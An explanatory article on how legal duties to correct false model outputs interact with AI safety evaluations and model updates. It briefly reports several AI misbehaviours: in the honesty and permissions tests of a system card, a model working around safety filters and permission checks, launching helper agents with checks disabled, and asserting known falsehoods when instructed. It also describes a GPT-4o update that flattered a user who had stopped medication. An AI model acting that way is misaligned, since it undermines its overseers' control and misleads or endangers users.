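# How legal duties to keep AI models accurate affect their safety evaluations

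## Accuracy duties, model updates and what a safety evaluation covers

Several bodies of law impose accuracy duties on AI developers, which are obligations to prevent, correct or remove false or outdated statements that their models make. Developers also run safety evaluations before release, testing how a model behaves and what harm it could do or help with. Accuracy duties can conflict with these evaluations because changing a model to make it more accurate produces a model that differs from the one the developer tested.

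Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, though it gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly. In March 2025 the Vienna privacy organisation noyb (2025) asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples). Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has the case, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. A ruling for Holmen would raise the questions of what OpenAI must change and which safety tests it must then run again.

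### How a model holds a fact

A language model is a large calculation that turns text into a prediction of the next word. Training sets the numbers in that calculation, called weights. The training program feeds the model some text, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After enough repetitions, the model produces fluent text. It also produces much true information, because it can better predict the word after "The capital of Norway is" if its weights somehow encode "Oslo".

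A developer who wants to correct a fact in a model has no single entry to look up and overwrite. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which a model merges its signals for "Michael" and "Jordan" into one internal pattern for the person. Further weights link that pattern to basketball, so the model makes the association whenever the pattern is active. Real models are less tidy than this. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced how two small open models complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the signals at some layers, the successive stages in which a model processes text, with signals from the same sentence about another person, such as Bill Gates. They then checked whether the model still answered "German". Recalling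 a fact usually took several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts had at least one backup route through a different set of layers.

Facts in a model's weights also go out of date, because the weights normally stay fixed after training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026. The models were released on September 1, 2026, so their weights were already out of date on anything that had changed over the summer.

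Models can also be less accurate on recent material that predates their training cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on medical guidelines from different years and found that accuracy fell at a roughly constant rate as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. One plausible explanation is that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text than older ones because there has been less time for other documents to cite them.

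A model can contain a new fact and still give the old one. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished all 696 of its districts, which made thousands of addresses outdated. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, questioned 67 models about the change and found that at least 20 contained information about it. Fourteen of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. When the question included a date after the reform, the figure rose to as much as 100%. An outdated answer is therefore weak evidence that the weights lack the current fact, and rewording the question is sometimes enough to correct it.

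### Wrong source, outdated source, no source

Holmen's case has little to do with ageing, because the statement about him was never true. False statements can also come from errors in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that large collections of text contain many errors and that models repeat some of them, but most of the paper concerns falsehoods that have no source.

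Their argument starts from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but nothing about a person's name predicts the day they were born. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays: no algorithm, however advanced, could do it without errors. If such a fact turns up only once in the training text, the model has had little chance to learn it, yet it has learned very well what an answer to the question looks like. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, meaning a model fresh from its first and largest round of training:

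$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday). The term $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it tends to be small after this first round of training. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With a billion examples, a fifth of them appearing once, the bound is about 19% minus $\delta$. The theorem already assumes error-free training text, so cleaning the data does not remove the problem.

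Developers can train a model to say that it does not know, so a finished product need not produce falsehoods. OpenAI's article compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. One declined to answer 52% of them and got 26% wrong, while the other declined 1% and got 75% wrong. They answered nearly the same share correctly, 22% and 24% respectively. How often a model invents things about obscure people thus depends heavily on how readily it abstains, a general tendency that has little to do with any particular person.

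An outdated answer and an invented one look alike to a user. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Llama 2, an older model. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, and for NK Lokomotiva it named a man who isn't in the record of the club's coaches. In six models, the researchers found that the two kinds of error arise through nearly identical internal steps and with similar confidence. A detector they trained on the models' internal signals could still tell them apart, scoring between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer with access to the weights may therefore be able to learn something about the origin of a false answer that the person complaining about it cannot.

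How a developer can correct an error depends on where it came from. The developer can replace an outdated fact with the current one, or find and remove the source of a copied error. The story about Holmen seems to have had no current fact to substitute and no source to remove, because according to the complaint, nobody had ever accused him of a crime.

### What a safety evaluation tests, and on what

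Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which runs to more than 200 pages, illustrates what a current safety evaluation contains. Capability tests measure what a model could help a malicious user do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Refusal tests check how the model responds to harmful requests, both single and spread over longer conversations, and whether it needlessly refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused the harmless requests, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

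Separate tests measure honesty. When Anthropic asked factual questions to be answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. It was also more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when it was instructed to and the harm seemed low. Other tests check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored during internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started helper agents with their permission checks switched off.

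Correcting one false biography is meant to affect only a tiny part of this list, somewhere among the factual questions. The underlying worry is that the same weights produce all the other results, so the correction could change those too.

Each of these results applies to one version of a model, meaning one fixed state of the weights together with the instructions, tools, document sources and filters that the model runs with. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable runs with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, has looser ones. The system card therefore states which of the two Anthropic tested in each group of tests. Unless it notes otherwise, the results come from the final state of the model, because earlier states from training can behave differently. Standing instructions can also change the results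 without any change to the weights. The model handled harmful requests better when Anthropic tested it on the company's own chat site, where every conversation begins with a set of safety instructions.

An update is any change to a deployed model or the system around it, from a new filter to a full retraining, so every update creates a new version. New versions arrive faster than complaints proceed. On November 9, ten weeks after the 5.1 models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors, again one underlying model in two configurations. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that by the time Holmen's complaint became public, OpenAI's reply was that the case concerned a previous version of ChatGPT.

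### Two senses of "void"

An update may void a safety evaluation in two senses, and either can happen without the other. The old results may no longer be good evidence, because the new version may behave differently. The evaluation may also no longer satisfy the law or the developer's own policy, so that the developer needs a new one.

In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, the model replied that it was proud of them. Tests of the earlier GPT-4o were poor evidence of how the updated model would behave. No rule required a new assessment of each such update, and the non-profit The Future Society reports in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* that most updates of the period were not comprehensively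 assessed. The group reviewed 143 changelogs published by five developers between October 2023 and January 2025, and judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase large-scale risks. That figure counts potential risk from things like new features and wider availability, so it does not measure how often an update made a model behave worse. OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update, restoring the earlier version, so the old test results again described the model in use.

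Rules for aircraft and medical devices can require a new assessment even when the old test results still apply. The Future Society notes that a substantial modification to either triggers a reassessment. Suppose the maker of a diagnostic device rewrites its software, and the new program returns the same results as the old one on ten thousand stored cases. The old performance figures are still good evidence about the device, but the maker needs a new assessment if the regulator's rules class a rewrite as substantial.

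Evidence from a safety evaluation can also weaken when nobody has updated the model. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low" previously. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) revised some of the alignment tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card and published the model's scores on the revised versions.

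### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that accuracy duties force developers to repeat their safety evaluations runs as follows:

1. The law demands that the developer correct the false statement.
2. The correction must change the model's weights.
3. Changed weights undermine the earlier test results.
4. A new evaluation is therefore due before the developer releases the corrected model.

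Each premise is open to dispute. Whether the law requires a correction depends partly on whether every invented sentence about an identifiable person counts as personal data, a question Jansen raises.

OpenAI and noyb already disagree about whether a correction has to change the model's weights. ChatGPT began to search the web when users asked about people, and it stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the false data may remain inside the model, and that nobody can be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. A correction made outside the weights would still matter for safety testing, because adding a filter or a web search also creates a new version, and Anthropic's chat site shows that instructions alone can change refusal results.

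The premise about test results is empirical. It depends on how far a change aimed at one fact affects the rest of what the model does, since the same weights are used for everything, and on whether it affects anything the safety tests measure. The last step shifts the meaning of "void" from weaker as evidence to no longer legally sufficient. Even if the old results are now weaker evidence, it is still unclear which rule requires new ones, how many of the tests it covers, and whether the corrected model has to wait for them while the uncorrected one stays in use.

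## What data protection law and courts require when a model makes false statements about people

In Europe, the argument that the law requires a correction rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. It covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Companies and associations cannot rely on the GDPR when a model makes false statements about them, but national law may protect their reputations. German courts have ordered Google and xAI to stop their systems from repeating particular claims.

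### What the GDPR requires

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody complains. Whether data counts as inaccurate depends on what the controller uses it for. But some data may lawfully go out of date, such as a record of where someone lived in 2019, and a controller can argue that a step is not "reasonable" because of its cost or technical difficulty.

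Article 16 gives individuals a right to rectification. They can require the controller to correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay and, depending on the purpose, to complete incomplete data. Article 17 gives them a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. Inaccuracy is not one of these grounds, so a person who wants a false statement erased will usually have to argue that keeping it is unlawful. The right to erasure also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.

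Under Article 12(3), the controller has one month to tell the person what it has done about a request. It can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the person about the extension within the first month.

These rules suit a database better than a language model. The articles don't mention model weights or retraining, so regulators have had to work out what counts as a "reasonable step" for a developer.

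### How France's regulator applies these rights to models

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, explains in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) how developers should handle a data subject's request from the moment it arrives. The guidance reflects how the CNIL interprets the GDPR but does not bind courts.

A developer has to establish whether a person wants the training data or the model corrected. Correcting the data does not change a model already trained on it, so the CNIL advises developers to tell people which of the two they are dealing with.

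If the request concerns the model, the developer must find out whether the model contains information about the person. The CNIL accepts that developers cannot generally locate everything a model has memorised about someone. It suggests that the person send in the prompts that produced the statement, and that the developer also test the model with a prepared list of questions. Sometimes the error comes from outside the weights, because many systems give the model web pages or other retrieved documents to read when it answers. The person may then have to take the request to whoever supplied the documents.

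The developer can also weigh the request against the burden of meeting it. Sensitive data and serious harm count in the person's favour. The CNIL's examples of harmful inaccuracies include false claims that someone has committed a crime or has died. The computing, staff and environmental burdens of complying count against the request, especially if the developer would have to retrain the model.

The CNIL gives two examples of how this balancing might turn out. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that draws on many public sources and properly informs users about what public figures do. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, a model that helps insurers was trained on real cases, and a claimant discovers that its answers reveal the financial settlement of their claim. The developer must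 in principle propose a way to meet the claimant's request, but the example doesn't require retraining. Neither example involves a false statement.

When the developer does have to act, the CNIL regards correcting the dataset and retraining the model on it as the most effective remedy, because this erases or rectifies the data in the model itself. The developer can retrain periodically and deal with many requests at once. If the next training run will come too late for the GDPR's deadline, the developer can use an output filter in the meantime, which blocks or alters certain answers outside the model. Retraining is possible only if the developer still has the training data, and the CNIL does not require a developer who cannot identify the people in a dataset to keep it just for this purpose.

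After retraining, the developer must supply the updated version to its users. If necessary, its contracts should require them to use only a regularly updated version. This will be awkward for customers who deliberately keep using the same version. The CNIL also wants developers to encourage anyone holding an earlier version to delete or replace it.

If retraining is disproportionate, whether for now or permanently, the developer can use filters instead, but must demonstrate that they work and that users cannot get round them. For systems whose purpose is not to produce personal data, the CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask such data to a blacklist of people who have complained. With a blacklist, a conspicuous gap in the answers may reveal who objected. Unlearning techniques change a model's weights to remove the influence of particular training data. The CNIL warns that if these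 techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

For safety evaluations, the permission to handle requests together may matter more than the preference for retraining. A correction that waits for the next scheduled training run goes into a model that the developer would have built and tested anyway. In the meantime, the temporary filter creates a new version but does not change the weights.

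The guidance is harder to apply to Holmen's case. Retraining corrects a model through changes to its dataset, but the false story about him seems not to have come from the dataset. A model retrained on the same data could invent the same story or a different one.

### The European Data Protection Board's draft

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has also addressed accuracy in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it adopted for public consultation on July 7, 2026. The guidelines mostly concern how developers collect web pages for training. To keep the data accurate, the Board recommends choosing official and well-maintained sources, recording when each page was collected, and checking random samples for errors before training.

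Paragraph 40 extends the accuracy principle from the training data to the finished model. Developers should consider the end result of training to minimise incorrect output. If they expect a model on the market to produce personal data, it should comply with the principle. A general chatbot that answers questions about people would presumably be covered, while a model that only writes software might not be. The paragraph does not cover how to correct an error after release, and the EDPB acknowledges elsewhere that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

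Paragraph 74 sets out an order of remedies. The controller should constantly monitor what its system produces. If sensitive data appears, it should immediately prevent a recurrence, for instance by strengthening an output filter or restricting certain prompts. In the longer term, it should also consider unlearning or an equivalent process. The Board adds that unlearning may become an alternative to both filters and retraining if it can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data.

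This paragraph of the draft covers only the special categories of data in Article 9, such as health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, and only where the developer collected them unintentionally. It is not a general rule about false statements, so it does not cover a wrong birth date. As worded, it also does not cover a false statement that someone was convicted of murder, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions separately in Article 10.

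### Two complaints against OpenAI

Two complaints by noyb could show how a regulator applies the accuracy principle to a chatbot. noyb filed the earlier one with the Austrian authority on April 29, 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb. ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him, and according to the complaint, OpenAI told him it was impossible to stop this. noyb also alleges that OpenAI failed to disclose what data had led to the false date or where that data came from.

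A model that has not learned Schrems's birthday will tend to guess it, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give. The complaint therefore tests whether "every reasonable step" requires anything of developers when they can predict that a model will make such errors but not which ones.

The complaint has made slow progress. According to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to settle the case with OpenAI in May 2024, then decided in September that it was not solely responsible for the case. In January 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units. The log's last entry, from December 2025, lists the case as still pending.

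In the Holmen case, noyb tried to keep its complaint from going to the Irish authority. It argued to the Norwegian authority that OpenAI's Dublin office had a small staff, mostly in sales, and no real control over the model, so the American company was the proper target and Norway could act against it directly. But by June 30, 2025, the Irish authority was in charge of the complaint. noyb's case page still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it.

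In the Holmen complaint, noyb mainly asks the regulator to require OpenAI to fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. noyb also asks for a temporary restriction on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and it suggests a fine. The fine-tuning request is loosely worded. noyb puts "fine-tune" in quotation marks, and OpenAI might achieve accurate results in other ways. The regulator could therefore grant the substance of the request without requiring any particular change to the model's weights.

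Ireland's Data Protection Commission has given little sign yet of how it will approach the question. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. The section of observations on AI has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. This is weak evidence of the Commission's views on the complaints, because the report covers voluntary discussions with companies, which the Commission keeps separate from formal inquiries.

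### What German courts have ordered

German courts have moved faster, in cases that organisations brought under national law. The campaigning association Campact objected to a post that xAI's chatbot Grok published on X on August 6, 2025. The post listed organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding and claimed that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

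On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg regional court granted an interim injunction against xAI over a statement posted by Grok, without an oral hearing (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because the statement was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but the company offered nothing in support. The judges held xAI responsible even though an AI had written the post, because xAI ran the account and had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there. They added that Grok's description of its own answers as based on facts would lead users to give them more weight.

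The order forbids xAI to make or spread the claim as it appeared in that post. Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes the effect as a duty to ensure that Grok no longer makes the false claim. The order does not prescribe how, so xAI can choose between a filter, an instruction to the model and a change to its weights. It is unclear whether the order is final, because the published copy and the summary in Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* both give its status as unknown.

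The Munich case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. When someone typed a Munich publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "fraud scheme". In January 2026, the overview for that search stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and lured customers into subscriptions. It also linked the company to unrelated firms. One source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

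The publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a legal warning on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they complained again through its online form. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24 Google asked for more information.

By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that machine learning had revised the text, so there was no longer any danger of repetition. The regional court, LG München I (2026), disagreed because Google had not signed a formal undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims and, even on Google's own account, nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. On May 28, 2026, the court issued an interim injunction covering eight statements about the publisher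 and seven about the subsidiary, with the same maximum penalties as in Hamburg. It refused to ban two other statements and declined to limit the order to Germany.

This injunction does not prescribe a technical means either, but its reasoning could affect which correction a developer chooses. A model's answers vary from one query to the next, so a statement that has disappeared may return on another attempt or after the next update. A developer facing a fine for each breach therefore has reason to prefer a correction it can verify. That may well be a crude filter, because a filter blocks a statement more predictably than a subtle change to the weights does.

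In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts normally treat a search engine as an intermediary that has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly responsible because the overview used its own words and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges were open to the idea that a duty to check arises only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained. Google could then have compared its summary with the linked pages, whereas the developer of a chatbot that answers from its weights has no such pages to compare.

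Other German courts have been more favourable to Google. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that a Berlin court rejected claims over AI-generated search results on June 1, 2026, days after the Munich judgment. The court reasoned that users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites, and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. The case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the ruling does not directly contradict the Munich one. In September 2025, according to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court dismissed a case brought by plastic surgeons because the AI overview was not false when read in full. The court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for false overviews.

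The Munich ruling may be overturned on appeal. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported in June that the judgment was not yet final and that Google would appeal.

Neither injunction interprets the GDPR's accuracy principle. The Munich court noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, but that it did not apply here because the claimants were companies. If Holmen sued in Germany, he would have to start from data protection law, where it is still in dispute what a model contains.

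### Whether a model holds personal data

If a model contains personal data, the rights to rectification and erasure apply to the model itself. Otherwise, they apply only to the data that goes into the model and the answers that come out, and the developer can comply without changing the weights. The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) is the best-known defender of the view that models do not contain personal data.

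The HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a model does not store people's names or statements about them, because of how it represents text. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller". Training then produces numbers that capture how such fragments relate to each other in different contexts.

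The EU's Court of Justice has treated items such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. Each of these points to a specific person or to something that belongs to one. The HmbBfDI thinks that a word fragment like "ller" does not, and nor does its statistical relation to other fragments.

Researchers have got models to reproduce personal details from their training data, which seems to be strong evidence that models contain personal data. The authority replies that such extraction usually takes a targeted attack. Under the Court's case law, information counts as personal data only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. An attack may meet neither condition, because it requires expertise and access to the training data for comparison, and could be illegal in Germany. A plausible answer about someone also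 does not prove memorisation, since the model may have produced it by chance.

The HmbBfDI concludes that the accuracy principle applies to the system around a model but not to the model itself. In its example, a person types their name into an organisation's chatbot and gets false information back. They can demand rectification and, where the conditions are met, erasure of at least the input and the output.

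Several replies dispute the premise that a model stores nothing about anyone. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most models memorise at least a small part of their training data, word for word or nearly so, and concludes that machine learning researchers should treat language models as personal data from the collection of training text through to publication. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so whether a model holds personal data depends on whether users of a particular application are reasonably likely to enter such a prompt.

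VISCHER's point exposes a weakness in the Hamburg argument. Anyone can ask a chatbot who heads the Swiss data protection authority and get a name, without attacking the model. The models that Hochman and colleagues studied could also state facts about particular people, even though recalling each fact usually involved several layers. It seems odd to deny that a model holds information about a person merely because the information is spread out, but the courts must decide whether that information meets the legal definition.

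Most of the official guidance also favours the critics. The CNIL states that large language models trained on public sources generally cannot count as anonymous, because users can extract information about people from them, especially public figures. The EDPB remarks that personal data is hard to delete from a model, which implies that a model can contain it. The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch notes that other supervisory authorities disagree with Hamburg. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* explains that, on the critics' view, a business using someone else's model has duties beyond handling corrections. If the model could reveal personal data, the business must also check whether the developer trained it lawfully, which would take considerable effort.

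Hamburg and the CNIL differ on noyb's objection that false data about Holmen may remain inside ChatGPT even though users no longer see it. In Hamburg's view, the model contains nothing that the GDPR could require OpenAI to correct, while in the CNIL's view it may contain such data, and a filter is the second-best remedy. The difference is smaller in practice because the CNIL accepts filters whenever retraining would be disproportionate.

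Hamburg's paper also argues against changing the weights, warning that developers cannot adjust a model's parameters selectively without risking its overall functionality. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge and the chatbot then brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. Anthropic amplified that representation on purpose, so the experiment shows that a change can spread through a model's behaviour, but not how often an ordinary correction would do so.

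### Whether an invented statement counts

Even if a model can hold personal data, a statement it invents might not be personal data. The GDPR protects information relating to a person, and one could argue that a fabricated murder is not information about anyone. Jansen suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime story about a neighbour, the result is a false account of a real person, but nobody would take it as fact. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen responded to a plain question about who he was, and it included his full name, his real home town, a date and a prison sentence. Under Jansen's test, that answer would very probably be personal data.

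The regulators seem to take this for granted. In the Hamburg authority's chatbot example, the person can have incorrect information rectified. The CNIL accepts that people may object to the processing of their data because of harmful hallucinations. If a court decided otherwise, the accuracy principle would not apply to such statements, and the person would have to rely on national rules against defamation.

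A person can therefore have a right to have an invented answer corrected even when the weights contain no false record about them. It is also unclear what the accurate answer would be. For someone as obscure as Holmen, it is probably "I don't know." Training a model to give that answer about one man is a narrow change, but training it to do so for everyone it has too little information about would change how it answers a great many questions.

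### Whether anyone has ordered retraining

None of these complaints and lawsuits has yet led to an order to retrain a model because it was inaccurate. The German injunctions ban statements and let the company choose how to comply. The Irish authority has more freedom because Article 58(2)(d), the provision on which noyb relies, lets a regulator order a controller to comply with the GDPR and, where appropriate, specify how and by when. The authority could tell OpenAI to fine-tune or retrain its model, or simply require it to stop ChatGPT from making false statements about Holmen.

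## Accuracy duties that go beyond personal data

A drug dose is not personal data, because it is not about anyone. A patient who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot therefore cannot use the GDPR to have it corrected, however dangerous it is. Other rules cover general facts like this. The EU AI Act sets accuracy requirements for some AI systems, China regulates chatbots offered to the public, and the US government puts accuracy terms into its contracts for language models. An accuracy duty can require a model to be right at release, to stay right afterwards, or only to perform as well as its maker claims. A duty to stay right is the most likely to force an update, because facts change after the developer has finished testing.

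### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, of which there are two kinds. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit assessment. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because people ask it medical questions.

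The first paragraph of *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistently maintain it throughout their lifecycle, so the duty continues after release. A system can reach that level while still making some errors, so the duty gives nobody a right to have a particular answer corrected. The Act does not set the level, but it asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy.

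When the facts change, "consistently" probably requires the provider, the company responsible for the system, to keep the system's answers accurate, because accuracy depends on whether the answers match the facts. This is debatable, since a model with fixed weights is consistent in the sense that it keeps giving the same answers. The separate robustness requirement helps less here. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance, and a revised guideline does not disrupt the system in any ordinary sense.

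Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A metric might be the share of correct answers to a fixed set of questions. The provider's own claim then becomes a standard for judging the product.

Article 15(4) covers systems that keep learning after release, though it does not require any system to do so. Suppose a hospital tool suggests doses, doctors accept most of the suggestions, and the resulting patient records become training data for the same tool. The tool then learns from its own earlier answers, and an outdated dose seems better supported with each round without any new evidence. The Act calls this a feedback loop. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The hospital tool's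 maker could, for instance, exclude records in which a doctor simply accepted a suggestion.

None of these duties applies yet. Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to December 2, 2027. For Annex I products, the date is now August 2, 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the burden on companies comes partly from delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment bodies.

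Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. The AI Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that can require a new assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption might discourage thorough corrections, because replacing an old system's underlying model may bring the system under Article 15, while a patch can leave it exempt.

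### China's rules for public chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that reach the public through another company's software. They do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

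Article 4(5) requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make its output more accurate and reliable. Article 7 imposes a similar duty to improve the truth and accuracy of training data. Both require effort, but neither sets a level of accuracy or a deadline for reaching it. The government's April 2023 draft was much stricter and required generated content to be true and accurate. Few if any language models could have met that standard. The law firm Han Kun Law (2023) describes the final text as more tolerant of immature services.

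Article 14 goes further by requiring a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, make corrections through measures "such as model optimization training", and report to the authorities. Optimisation training is further training of an existing model, so the Measures, unlike the GDPR, name a change to the weights as a remedy. The words "such as" leave room for other remedies, so a provider could argue that a filter is enough. However, the article lists stopping the content separately from correcting the model, which suggests that blocking an answer may not always satisfy the duty.

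The draft would also have given providers three months to prevent illegal content from being generated again, through optimisation training. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key takeaways from China's finalized generative artificial intelligence measures* (2023), the government removed this requirement from the final version. The change matters for safety testing because a fixed deadline would have forced developers to retrain whether or not they had time to evaluate the result. Under the final text, a provider can block the content at once and leave the training for its next planned update, much as the CNIL allows in France. In individual cases, Article 21 still allows the authorities to order corrections within a set period and to suspend the service if the provider refuses.

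Article 4 prohibits "fake and harmful information" where other laws ban it, alongside content such as incitement to subversion. An error is therefore not automatically illegal content, and an outdated train timetable would be unlikely to qualify. Article 14 provides a strong remedy for illegal content, but that category overlaps only partly with inaccuracy.

A provider that retrains its model does not necessarily have to file it again. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms. For changes to a filing, it refers to China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a provider ten working days to update its filing when the filed information changes. This information includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report. Correcting one fact would normally leave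 the algorithm type and field of use unchanged, but a large retraining could make the report out of date.

Testing again is separate from filing again. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements under which providers should carry out another security assessment themselves after important model updates, but the document did not define "important". A national standard on the same subject has followed, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an English translation, includes a note expressing doubt about whether the authorities can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

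### "Truth-seeking" models for the US government

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI models to be accurate, but it does have rules about which models the government may buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued on July 23, 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order does not regulate the private market or give the public a right to sue. A vendor that breaks the resulting contract terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then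 ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the model.

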